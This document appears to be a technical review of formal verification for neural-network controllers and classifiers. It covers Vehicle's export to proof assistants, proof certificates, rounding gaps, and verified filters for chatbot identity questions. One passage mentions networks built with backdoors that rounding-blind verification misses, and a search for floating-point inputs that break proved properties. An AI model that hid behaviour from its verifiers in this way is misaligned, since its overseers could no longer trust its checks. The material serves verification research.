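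Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first infinite-horizon proof in a general-purpose proof assistant for a continuous system with a neural controller. It is a study of a method, not of a medical device. They assume the network gives medically useful doses and mention only simulated data for its training. The network they verified has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and they trained it to show that some network can satisfy the specification. A device that never gives the drug would also satisfy it.

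Several simplifications make the proof easier than the real task. The network receives the exact concentration, whereas even the toy car has a noisy sensor. The patient's temperature and white blood cell count stay fixed during treatment, although Marabou's result covers all values in the permitted ranges. The total concentration counts only the device's own doses, so any drug already in the blood affects the first decision and then disappears from the model. The Rocq proof works for any positive $k_a$ and $k_e$ that differ, but Marabou needs specific values, so a patient with other rates requires a new verification run. With the rates in the exported file and 2 units of time between doses, less than 1% of a dose's peak is left when the next one arrives, so the doses hardly accumulate, even though accumulation is the main danger that the theorem rules out.

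The published files also have a small logical gap. Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the specification because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities. In the adapted version, the dose must always be greater than zero, and it must be less than 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose raises the predicted peak above 30, which the safety theorem forbids. The excess is at most 0.00004 and has no medical importance, but it means that the adapted properties, as printed, are not sufficient for the theorem. Daggitt and colleagues note that the original properties are sufficient, and a slightly lower limit in the specification would fix the adapted ones. Their printed verification command also swaps the values of $k_a$ and $k_e$. This is probably a misprint, because the bounds for the exponentials fit the values in the exported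 file.

### Computing all reachable states

Other researchers use reachability analysis to verify the network and its surroundings together, without a proof assistant. Tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR-Express start with the set of all possible initial states. They calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for that number of steps.

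Its great advantage is automation, since nobody has to find $\Phi$ or think of a quantity like $q_t$. However, the guarantee usually covers only the steps that the tool has calculated, and Daggitt and colleagues write that there are rarely more than a few hundred steps.

The car example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a simple tool stores a separate range for each quantity and uses only the fact that the controller satisfies $\Phi$. After one step, the position lies between −1 and 1 and the velocity between −3.75 and 3.75. The wind speed at the second step lies between −2 and 2. Adding the extremes puts the car up to 6.75 metres from the centre, far off the road. But these extremes cannot occur together, because the controller steers against the displacement caused by the wind. Real tools use more elaborate shapes that record some of the connections between quantities, but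 the calculations take longer and the errors still build up over time.

A reachability tool can sometimes give a guarantee for any number of steps, if a later set of reachable states fits inside an earlier one. This never happens for the car, because the range of possible wind speeds keeps growing. The inductive proof avoids this problem by tracking $q_t$, which stays bounded even when the wind speed does not. Reachability analysis may well be the better choice for a controller that only has to work for a short manoeuvre, since a guarantee for a few hundred steps is then enough.

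### A proof in two tools, joined on paper

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer also split the problem into a part about the network and a part about its surroundings. They checked the network with NCubeV, a specialised verifier, and proved the second part in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine computer control with differential equations. Their result holds for unlimited time, but, as Daggitt and colleagues point out, they combined the two proofs on paper. No program confirmed that both tools had worked on the same property, so a difference in units or in a single bound could have gone unnoticed. Vehicle's export removes this manual step. Teuber has since joined the Vehicle project and built its Isabelle/HOL backend.

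Physical systems often require non-linear conditions, which NCubeV accepts but Vehicle cannot yet pass to a verifier. Vehicle's language can express these conditions, but the verifiers that handle them do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle needs to connect to them. The 2026 paper therefore does not include the standard benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, the annual competition for verifying computer-controlled physical systems.

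### Could the network go inside the proof assistant?

Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons why they consider it infeasible to define the network in the proof assistant and prove everything there. This would be the most direct solution, and it would need no callback, stored result or axiom.

The most important reason is size. A trained network may have millions of weights, and PyTorch has about 3,500 operators. Earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three operators, and checking reportedly became too slow as networks grew. The number of weights is a more serious obstacle than the number of operators, because any one network uses only a few operators. Small controllers like the one in the dosing study consist of little more than weighted sums and a maximum with zero. The second reason is that compiling the specification inside the proof assistant could also be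 too slow if the network has many inputs.

Two more reasons concern training and deployment. Proof assistants lack links to training libraries, though Chevallier and colleagues have partly overcome this. Engineers also often deploy a finished network on custom chips, and Daggitt and colleagues know of no proof assistant that supports this. Engineers could still train and deploy the network elsewhere and import a copy for the proof. They would have to import it again after every round of training, but a program could do that, and a hash could show when it was necessary.

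The last two reasons would remain even if proof assistants became much faster. A training and verification system built inside Rocq would not help people who work in Isabelle/HOL. And engineers who only want to train and verify a network are unlikely to learn a proof assistant, because Vehicle lets them stay in Python.

Because Vehicle keeps the network outside the proof assistant, its users have to trust Vehicle's compiler and the verifier as well as the proof assistant, and they cannot reason about the inside of the network. Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical case that requires such reasoning. If one arose, they expect that engineers could divide the network into smaller parts, each with its own specification.

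## How far can the result be trusted?

The proof that the car stays on the road takes the controller's property from Vehicle, which relies on its own compiler and on Marabou's answer. A real car would also run the network in rounded arithmetic, on inputs that other code prepares. If there is an error at any of these points, the proof could still succeed, but the theorem might not apply to the car.

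### What Agda proves about the compiler

Daggitt and colleagues wrote a formal semantics for Vehicle's core language and for the languages that its training and verification backends produce. They proved in Agda that the compilations to queries and to losses are both sound. They also proved that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", so that training aims at the same property that Marabou checks. Their 2025 paper does not explain that sense and refers to a public repository for the proofs.

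For the car, soundness of the queries means that `safe` holds exactly when neither query has a solution. With DL2, one can write down what agreement between the two backends should look like. If $R$ is the region of valid readings, then

$$\max_{(c,p)\in R}\ \text{loss}(f,c,p)=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{neither query has a solution}$$

This equivalence concerns the loss at the worst pair of readings, which the training program may not find. It also depends on the logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" adds two truth values and caps the sum at 1, so two alternatives that are each half true make a fully true statement. A verifier would reject that statement because neither alternative holds. A theorem that covers all of Vehicle's logics has to allow for such cases, which may explain the loose wording.

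The proofs treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers. They also cover a mathematical description of the compiler, not the Haskell program that engineers run, so a bug in the Haskell code could still produce a wrong query. The same applies to the 2023 work on error messages, for which Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to verify a procedure that compiles specifications for general logic solvers.

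The newer compiler for VNN-LIB has to write fractions as decimals, so the result also depends on how it rounds them. If it rounded a lower bound of 1/3 up to 0.334, the query would leave out some inputs, and the verifier could miss a counterexample among them. Rounding down to 0.333 would only add inputs. Daggitt and colleagues describe their algorithm as numerically sound. A machine-checked proof of this would need an exact definition of what a VNN-LIB query means, and Roy and colleagues offer their Agda version of the standard as a basis for such proofs.

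### What the theorem about the proof backend assumes

For the export to proof assistants, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) proved on paper that if a specification is well typed and the translation succeeds, the result is also well typed and differs from the original only in that each Boolean expression becomes one or more expressions with the same meaning. The two copies of `neg` are an example.

The proof assumes that the type checker, the solver that fills in unknown types, and the step that makes the copies are all correct. These three parts make up nearly the whole translation. The rest is a short list that gives the Boolean version of each logical operation and its version for propositions. The printed list mistakenly gives "or" as the Boolean version of "implies". Since "false implies false" is true but "false or false" is false, an `if` whose condition contains an implication could take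 the wrong branch in the exported code. This is probably a misprint, but the proof also assumes that the list is correct, so it could not have exposed a real error there.

The theorem also covers only the translation into an intermediate form. A separate function for each proof assistant then prints the final text, and this step is unproved. It could introduce errors like the missing brackets in the car's Rocq file.

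Vehicle's compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the set of programs whose errors could make a proof assistant accept a false theorem. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low because Vehicle's language is much smaller than a proof assistant's logic. That is a fair argument about the meaning of formulas, but it is less reassuring about mistakes in printing them, which can happen even in a simple language.

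### A record that another program can check

If Marabou reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But if it reports that there is none, the user has to trust a large program optimised for speed. A proof certificate records the reasoning behind a report of no counterexample, in a form that a much simpler program can check.

Take a network with a single neuron, $y=\max(0,\,2x-1)$, and suppose that $y$ must stay below 1.5 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The verifier looks for a solution with $y\ge 1.5$. The neuron has two cases. If it is off, $y=0$, which contradicts $y\ge 1.5$ directly. If it is on, $y=2x-1$, and the certificate lists a multiplier for each condition: 2 for $1-x\ge 0$, 1 for $y-1.5\ge 0$ and 1 for the equation $2x-1-y=0$. The checker multiplies and adds:

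$$2(1-x)+(y-1.5)+(2x-1-y)=-0.5$$

Any solution would make the left side zero or more, but the unknowns cancel and leave −0.5, so this case has no solution either.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The verifier may take a long time to find them, but the checker only does arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. For a larger network, the certificate is a tree of cases with a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. Thirty neurons with two cases each could give more than a billion branches, although a verifier can usually rule out most of them early. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the underlying problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so some certificates will probably be long.

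Marabou can produce certificates for networks with several kinds of piecewise-linear neurons, and it includes a checker for those certificates. The checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect both it and the verifier. If a branch ended with −0.0000001 instead of −0.5, rounding alone might have made the value negative.

Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a checker in Imandra that calculates with exact numbers, and used Imandra to verify it. Exact arithmetic makes the checker more reliable but slower, because the numbers keep getting longer through a long calculation. Multiplying two numbers with 24 binary digits can give a result with 48, whereas a floating-point number always has the same length. Cordeiro and colleagues say only that performance is limited. They suggest writing the checking algorithm in several languages so that users can choose between precision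 and speed.

Vehicle does not use certificates yet. Daggitt and colleagues listed them as future work in August 2026, so the export still relies on the stored result and, in Agda and Rocq, on file hashes. A hash can show that the network has changed, but not that Marabou's result was wrong.

They expect certificates to fit in "seamlessly". In Isabelle/HOL, for example, an imported certificate could prove that a concrete network satisfies the assumption `safe`. But the checker needs the network's weights, because equations such as $y=2x-1$ come from them, and the same paper argues that defining realistic networks inside a proof assistant is impractical. Checking certificates inside the proof assistant looks plausible for small controllers like the car's. For large networks, a verified checker outside the proof assistant seems more realistic, but the proof assistant would then have to trust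 that checker instead of Marabou.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A certificate with exact arithmetic proves a statement about an exact network, but computers usually run networks in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. The difference can decide whether a property holds. Consider a neuron that adds three terms:

$$y=x+16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216$$

In exact arithmetic $y=x$, so $y$ is at least 0.5 whenever $x$ is between 0.6 and 1, and a verifier that works with real numbers can prove this. In single precision, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding an $x$ of at most 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again after rounding, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0, so the proved property fails for every $x$ between 0.6 and 1.

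The answer is right if the computer cancels the two large numbers before it adds $x$. ONNX does not record the order of additions within a neuron, so the same file can validly produce either result. The order can vary even on a single machine, because graphics processors split a sum among many parallel units. Cordeiro and colleagues list other causes. Software may choose a different convolution algorithm depending on the workload, merge neighbouring layers to save time, or use a mathematical library that rounds incorrectly.

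The numbers in this example are artificial, but researchers have exploited the same weakness. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard developed an algorithm that takes a network proved to satisfy a property over the real numbers and searches for inputs on which the floating-point version violates it. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors, hidden behaviour that verification cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Conversely, on some competition benchmarks, verifiers have reported counterexamples that do not exist when the network runs in floating point.

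For ordinary networks, a safety margin is a possible remedy. When a neuron adds $n$ products $t_1,\ldots,t_n$ in single precision, the rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u\sum_{i}|t_i|,\qquad u=2^{-24}\approx 6\times10^{-8}$$

whatever the order of the additions. With 784 products whose sizes add up to 100, this comes to about 0.005. For the artificial neuron it comes to about 6, far more than the values that matter. An engineer who follows these errors through all the layers might find that the car controller's output is never off by more than 0.01. It would then be enough to prove the property with a limit of 1.24, since the running network would stay below 1.25. The bound assumes that the hardware really uses single precision and adds up the products directly, so a faster convolution method would need a bound of its own.

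Vehicle does not calculate such a margin. Its semantics assumes real numbers, and Daggitt and colleagues call handling rounded and low-precision networks an open problem. VNN-LIB 2.0 at least lets a query state this assumption by declaring a network's numbers as `real`. Under Roy and colleagues' formal definition, a network file matches such a declaration if its tensors have the right shapes, whatever type of number the file contains.

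Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Quantised networks use small integers, typically of 8 bits, and adding integers in any order gives the same result as long as the sums don't exceed the available range. These networks need different verifiers, based on logic for fixed-length binary numbers or on integer programming. One could also apply an ordinary software verifier to the code that runs the network. Cordeiro and colleagues report that neural network code is hard for these tools to verify because of its size and complexity, while automated testing currently works better but cannot prove that errors are absent.

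### What an ONNX file leaves open

The verifier reads an ONNX file, usually converted from a network trained in PyTorch or TensorFlow. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, and ONNX offers no way to convert the file back for comparison. Most publications assume that a proof about the file also applies to the original network.

The file itself is ambiguous because ONNX has no formal semantics. In September 2024 its documentation described convolution, the central operation in many image networks, only as an operation that takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Convolution slides a small list of numbers, the filter, along the data. Mathematicians reverse the filter first, but machine-learning libraries normally do not. With the data (1, 2, 3) and the filter (1, 0, −1), the result is −2 without reversal and 2 with it. Tools agree in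 practice because their developers copy the existing libraries, but no definition requires them to.

Part of the ONNX community has set up a working group to write a restricted version of the standard, called a profile, for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort embryonic in early 2025. If it succeeds, its definitions could provide what VNN-LIB 2.0 requires of a network format. A query would then have an exact meaning, from the specification down to each operation in the network file.

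They cite two measurements that indicate how much platforms can differ. One group repeated a training run on different platforms and found a 2.9% difference in accuracy. Another compared whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing, and found a 6% difference. Neither figure measures how often a verified property fails. The first shows that repeating the training may produce a different network, which needs its own verification. Much of the second may come from the code that runs before the network, the embedding function $e$, rather than from the network.

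### A correct proof of the wrong property

Even if every program in the chain were perfect, the specification could still be wrong. Suppose the engineer mistypes one constant in the car's specification:

```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 2.0) / 8.0
```

The program in the car correctly adds 4. If the engineer trains the controller with the faulty specification, training might produce this network:

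$$f(x_0,x_1)=8x_1-16x_0+2$$

Under the faulty specification, the network returns $p-2c$ for a current reading $c$ and a previous reading $p$, so the sum that must stay within 1.25 of zero is exactly 0 for every pair. Marabou would prove the property, and a certificate would confirm the result. In the car, however, the inputs are $(c+4)/8$ and $(p+4)/8$, and the network returns $p-2c-2$. The sum is then −2 for every pair of readings, so the property never holds in the car, even though Marabou would have proved it.

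With a constant wind and a perfect sensor, the car settles 2 metres to one side of the centre line. With the worst wind and sensor error that the specification allows, it ends up 3.75 metres from the centre line, 0.75 metres off the road. Agda would not detect the error, because the model of the car calls the exported `normalise`, which contains the same mistake. A single test with both readings on the centre line would reveal it, because the output should be 0 under the specification, but the program in the car gets −2.

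An impossible precondition has a different effect. Suppose the engineer swaps the two limits on the current reading:

```
3.25 <= x ! currentSensor <= -3.25
```

No number is both at least 3.25 and at most −3.25. Neither query can have a solution, so Marabou reports success at once, even for a controller that always returns 1,000. The certificate would be short and valid. After normalisation, the bounds require $x_0\ge 0.90625$ and $x_0\le 0.09375$, and adding them gives

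$$(x_0-0.90625)+(0.09375-x_0)=-0.8125$$

This is the one-dimensional version of what happens when nobody divides a dataset's pixel values by 255.

The proof about the whole car catches a precondition that is too narrow, although it cannot catch the wrong constant. To use `safe`, the Agda proof must first show that the readings of a car on the road satisfy `SafeInput`, which is impossible with the swapped limits. Engineers who stop after verification don't have this protection, but they can add a property that holds only if a solution exists, such as the earlier requirement that some valid pair of readings produces an output above 1. That requirement fails if there are no valid readings.

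The specification for the dosing device in the 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues includes several checks of this kind. Six of its properties concern only the parameters, requiring, for example, that the volume is positive and that the absorption and elimination rates differ. If the two rates were swapped, as they are in the printed command, they would still pass all six checks. Rocq would then be unable to prove the bounds on the exponentials, which would reveal the error. Rocq also handles the condition that doses lie far enough apart, which Vehicle cannot check because the time of the peak may be irrational.

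None of these checks can show whether 1.25 was the right limit for a real car, or whether the model of the wind is realistic. Someone who understands the problem has to judge both.

### Five features and the tools that have them

In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou, compared tools on five features. They checked whether each tool has rigorous semantics, deals with the embedding gap and the implementation gap (between the network the verifier analyses and the one that runs), produces proof certificates, and supports training. The table gives their ratings for four tools, with later changes in brackets. A tick can mean that a tool only partly solves the problem.

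| Feature | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous semantics | yes | yes | no | no (now for queries, through VNN-LIB 2.0) |
| Embedding gap | yes | no (partly, through graph editing) | no | no |
| Implementation gap | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proof certificates | no | no | yes | no |
| Training | yes | no | no | no |

The change for α,β-CROWN concerns only its query language. VNN-LIB 2.0 now defines exactly what the tool should decide, but does not prove that the tool's answers are correct. The change for CAISAR is a correction, because its graph editing dates from 2024. Vehicle's ratings have not changed.

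The ratings for the implementation gap look generous. CAISAR probably has its tick because its specifications use floating-point types, but the verifiers it uses may still calculate with real numbers. A mismatch between single and double precision may also cause maraboupy's false counterexamples. Marabou's tick is puzzling, since Cordeiro and colleagues name it as a typical verifier for real-valued networks. The tick may refer to work on networks with binary values, some of which Marabou can handle.

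The comparison also included four more specialised tools. QEBVerif and Aster work on quantised networks and have a tick only for the implementation gap. CBMC and ESBMC verify ordinary software and have ticks for rigorous semantics and the implementation gap. They can also produce proofs of a general kind, but not the multipliers that Marabou records.

No tool had all five features, and none of the four in the table has all five now. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally like a single language with dependent types for the whole process, including training and the code that runs the network. Such a language would reject floating-point code for a specification over real numbers, because nobody could prove that the code behaves like real numbers. They admit that this would be very hard to build, because every library for fast arithmetic would need a proof or a verified replacement, and people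 already have established tools for each step.

Their more modest proposal is to keep the existing tools and formally describe what each one accepts and guarantees, if possible with a certificate for every result. They rate this as providing every feature except a solution to the implementation gap. Vehicle already connects separate tools in this way, so certificates from Marabou would bring it close to that proposal. The proof would still not describe the rounded arithmetic that the car's network runs in.

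## What if the inputs are sentences or pictures?

The car's embedding function, $e(x)=(x+4)/8$, is a short linear formula that is easy to invert, so every vector within the limits stands for a pair of readings in metres. Vehicle's compiler relies on this when it removes the metres from a query and when it converts a counterexample back. In the 2025 paper on Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues include text and images among the objects that a problem space may contain, but these have no comparable formula.

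For a sentence, $e$ is usually an encoder, a large neural network that turns text into a vector. Nobody can invert it, and most vectors near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence. An engineer could verify the encoder together with the network that uses its output, but the verifier would then have to search over sequences of words, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $6\times10^{44}$ ten-word sequences. A common compromise is to verify only a small classifier that receives the encoder's vectors.

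### A filter for a chatbot

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, took this approach for a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. Users can phrase the question in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". A classifier placed in front of the chatbot's language model would recognise these questions and pass them to a simple rule-based program that always answers correctly.

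The experiments used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask whether the speaker is a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, and the classifier must recognise the 1,417 medical ones so that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. The smallest encoder has 22 million weights. The classifier behind it takes 30 numbers, has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns two scores, which makes 4,226 weights. The verification covered only the classifier, which is about five thousand times smaller than the smallest encoder.

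The property is a form of local robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same, correct answer for every vector in a region. The difficulty is choosing regions that contain the right sentences.

### Regions built from rewordings

The simplest region is a cube around a sentence's vector, in which each of the 30 numbers may change by at most $\varepsilon$. This takes no account of what the sentence means. Casadio and colleagues therefore also generated variants of each sentence. Some have typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), some have altered words, and others are complete rewordings by a language model. The encoder turns the sentence and its variants into vectors $v_0,\ldots,v_b$, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. In coordinate $j$, the box runs from

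$$\min_i v_{ij}\quad\text{to}\quad\max_i v_{ij}$$

Such a box can include a lot of unwanted space. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and a sentence and its two variants lie at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7). All three are on a diagonal line, but the box also contains points off that line, such as the corner (0.2, 0.7). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment through the three points. In 30 dimensions, a standard method called singular value decomposition finds suitable directions, and Casadio and colleagues used it to rotate all their boxes. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would fit even better, but it takes too long to compute in so many dimensions.

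For larger boxes that cover many sentences, they added a shrinking step. If a known sentence of the wrong class lies in the box, the program moves one side inward, just past that sentence, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences. But vectors close to the excluded sentence may stay inside. If the classifier correctly rejects those too, no verifier can prove the property for that box.

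### Which sentences does a proof cover?

Proving a property for a region is of no practical use if no new sentence falls inside that region. So besides the share of regions for which the verifier proved the property, Casadio and colleagues measured what they call generalisability, the share of newly generated variants whose vectors fall inside the regions. The table gives both percentages for a classifier without special training. The verifier was ERAN, which uses approximate bounds. The boxes for the robot questions use word changes, and those for the medical queries use rewordings by a language model called Polyjuice.

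| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 88.7 | 2.0 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
| Cube, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.0 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
| Box around a sentence's variants | 1.8 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| One box for the whole class, shrunk | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 |

ERAN proved almost all of the smallest medical cubes, but only 10 of 11,209 variants fell inside them. Reporting only the proof rate would leave out how few new sentences the cubes cover. The boxes around variants balance proof rate and coverage better, especially for medical queries.

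Marabou is more precise than ERAN and proved 11.7% of the robot boxes and 61.6% of the medical ones. Also training the classifier on the vectors in each box where it did worst raised these figures to 45.1% and 82.2%. Just adding variants to the training data lowered the medical figure from 61.6% to 38.2%.

The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the same kinds of program produced the variants for both the boxes and the test. The table also counts variants inside regions that the verifier failed to prove.

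A later experiment counted only the variants inside proved boxes. The variants combined typing errors, word changes and rewordings by Vicuna, a chatbot model with 13 billion weights. With the best classifier, Marabou proved 21.9% of the robot boxes, which contained 21.7% of the robot variants, and 73.5% of the medical boxes, which contained 70.6% of the medical variants. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion weights, it proved only 11.6% of the robot boxes and 24.9% of the medical boxes.

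The extra training also made the robot classifier flag more sentences. It recognised 98.9% of the questions about identity in the test set, up from 91.3%, but only 85.1% of the sentences it flagged were such questions, down from 95.7%. This trade-off is acceptable for this filter because an unnecessary "I am a machine" does little harm.

### Sentences that should not be there

A region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If the new sentence's vector lies in a box for which the property has been proved, the classifier is certain to misclassify it.

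Casadio and colleagues measure this with the embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The highest value was 3 of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%, and they found no errors for medical queries. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". They conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe in practice.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. The counts change with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same, so the counts apparently include only proved boxes. Marabou proved about 744 of the 3,400, so the rate is 0.4%. More importantly, the test sentences all come from the dataset's wrong class and its variants. A bad rewording of a genuine question about identity is inside the box by construction, but the measure does not count it.

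Such rewordings are fairly common. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which ones, so these figures are rough. For the best classifier, a filter had first removed variants whose vectors pointed in a clearly different direction from the original's. This probably helped, but the filter relies on the same encoder whose reliability is in doubt.

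### Two meanings of "embedding gap"

For the car, the meaning of the property is clear, and closing the embedding gap means translating it through $e$ and $u$. Casadio and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean that most vectors correspond to no sentence, and that the encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together.

The two senses differ at the linking lemma, which requires $A(p)$ to imply $P(e(p))$, meaning that every object with the property $A$ must have a vector in the region $P$. For the car, $A$ limits two readings, and simple algebra proves the implication. For the chatbot, $A$ means "this sentence asks whether I am a machine", which has no formal definition. Generalisability estimates from examples how often the implication holds. The embedding error concerns the reverse direction, whether a sentence whose vector lies in the region has the property. Both are measured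 on generated sentences, so this part of the argument would remain unproved even with a perfect verifier.

### Counting edits instead of judging meaning

Other researchers avoid the question of meaning by defining exactly which edits a guarantee covers. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives convolutional text classifiers certificates covering up to a set number of character insertions, deletions and replacements.

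The guarantee is deterministic, but the number of edits doesn't reliably measure a difference in meaning. One edit can turn "cat" into "bat", and two questions with the same meaning may share very few letters.

*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against changes to a limited number of words. It uses randomised smoothing, which randomly alters the input many times and takes the model's majority answer. If enough of the answers agree, this shows, with a small probability of error, that changing a few words would not change the majority answer. But replacing "now" with "not" in "It is now safe to take these painkillers" counts as only one change, even though it reverses the meaning.

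A specification based on synonyms comes closer to capturing meaning. In *S-GBT* (2026), an attacker may replace each word with one of its nearest neighbours in the encoder's vector space. A 20-word sentence with eight neighbours per word has $9^{20}$ versions, about $10^{19}$, so a certificate covers far more of them than testing could. But near neighbours are not always synonyms, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors.

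*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) asks people to supply the meaning. For each text, they list some edits that preserve it and some that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. Let $R_{\text{inv}}$ be the largest distance from the text's vector to that of a harmless edit, and $R_{\text{sig}}$ the smallest distance to that of a significant one. The certificate concerns the gap

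$$\Delta^2=R_{\text{sig}}^2-R_{\text{inv}}^2$$

With distances of 0.5 and 0.3, the gap is 0.16, and a threshold of 0.4 separates the two lists. An encoder that gives every text the same vector is perfectly stable but has a gap of zero. The certificate covers only the listed edits, and the paper states that stability "is not a semantic property of the encoder".

Size limits what the stricter methods can do. Casadio and colleagues put the limit for α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of weights, while BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. Researchers have applied randomised smoothing to BERT and to the larger model Alpaca, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose to verify a small filter in front of the language model and leave the model itself unverified.

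### What pixel distance leaves out

Every vector of valid pixel values is a picture, though most look like noise. The usual robustness property, which limits each pixel's change to $\varepsilon$, covers slight sensor noise and many deliberate manipulations, but few of the changes that matter on a road. If a black stripe on a white background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, which is ten times the limit when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The property also doesn't normally cover the same traffic sign at dusk, from another angle or under snow.

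A larger $\varepsilon$ does not solve this. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, a uniformly grey picture is within $\varepsilon$ of every other picture, so no network can be robust around two pictures of different classes. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the property becomes impossible to satisfy long before the region includes the changes that a driver would consider minor.

### A network inside the specification

Suppose a car must brake whenever a stop sign appears in its camera. To write this over pixels, someone would have to describe every possible position, shape and orientation of a sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could do so would not need machine learning to detect signs. They propose to train a second network to detect them and use it as a condition in the property:

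$$\text{sign}(x)=\text{yes}\implies f(x)=\text{decelerate}$$

They call the detector a specification network. Both networks receive the same picture, and the verifier searches for one in which the detector finds a sign but $f$ does not brake. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tested it with networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. Vehicle and CAISAR allow several networks in one specification, so the same idea fits into their languages. In Vehicle, the core would look like this:

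```
signSeen : Image -> Bool
signSeen x = detector x ! yes > detector x ! no

@property
stops = forall x . validImage x and signSeen x => brakes x
```

One objection is that this is circular, because the property now depends on a network that nobody has specified or verified. If both networks miss a sign half covered by snow, the property holds for that picture even though the car drives past the sign.

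Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference detectors.

These replies are partly convincing. If the property holds for every picture, $f$ can miss a real sign only where the detector misses it too. So if the detector misses 1% of signs, $f$ misses at most 1% of the same signs. Engineers could also measure the misses of $f$ directly on the same pictures. The proof is therefore most useful when somebody has tested the detector far more thoroughly than they could test $f$, as would be true of a shared reference detector.

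However, a detector trained independently of $f$ is likely to classify noise differently from $f$, and the verifier searches all pixel values, including noise. Every noise picture that the detector misclassifies as a sign is a counterexample unless $f$ brakes. Using nearly the same network for both would avoid these disagreements but make the property almost trivial. Xie and colleagues suggest restricting the property to realistic pictures, but that would take another specification network with the same weakness.

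### Contracts for perception

A specification can also leave out the picture and limit only how wrong the network's result may be. The car proof already limits its sensor's error to 0.25 metres. If a camera and a network replaced the sensor, that limit would become a perception contract, an idea that Astorga and colleagues developed in 2023.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a map $M$ from each state of the system to the set of outputs that the perception component may produce there. For the car at position $z$,

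$$M(z)=[\,z-0.25,\ z+0.25\,]$$

The contract must meet two requirements. First, the component's output must lie in $M(z)$ for every state in the safe region and every condition in a chosen set, such as daylight in dry weather. Second, the system must stay safe whichever permitted outputs it receives. The earlier proof establishes the second requirement for the car by showing that, with an error of at most $b$, the car stays within $2.25+3b$ metres of the centre line. This bound is exactly 3 metres when $b=0.25$, but 3.15 metres when $b=0.3$, so the proof fails for the larger error.

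It is harder to show that the network satisfies the contract, because nobody has a complete formula for how a road looks to a camera. Researchers therefore build contracts from data. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports that the earlier work constructed them automatically and used them to verify several lane-keeping systems. The proof about the car is rigorous, but it assumes that the network satisfies the contract, which researchers have only tested. Suppose 3,000 independent test pictures all satisfy the contract. At 95% confidence, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 0.1%, which at ten pictures per second means one violation every 100 seconds on average.

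Contracts can also show where a system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm refines the contract using both data and the safety requirement. It identifies the states and surroundings in which the aircraft can land safely, and can discover conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

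A running system has no access to its true position, so it cannot look up $M(z)$. An inverse perception contract takes the network's output and gives how large the error could be. If the camera puts the car 2.5 metres from the centre line and the inverse contract allows an error of 0.4 metres, the controller can treat the car as 2.9 metres out, almost at the edge of the road.
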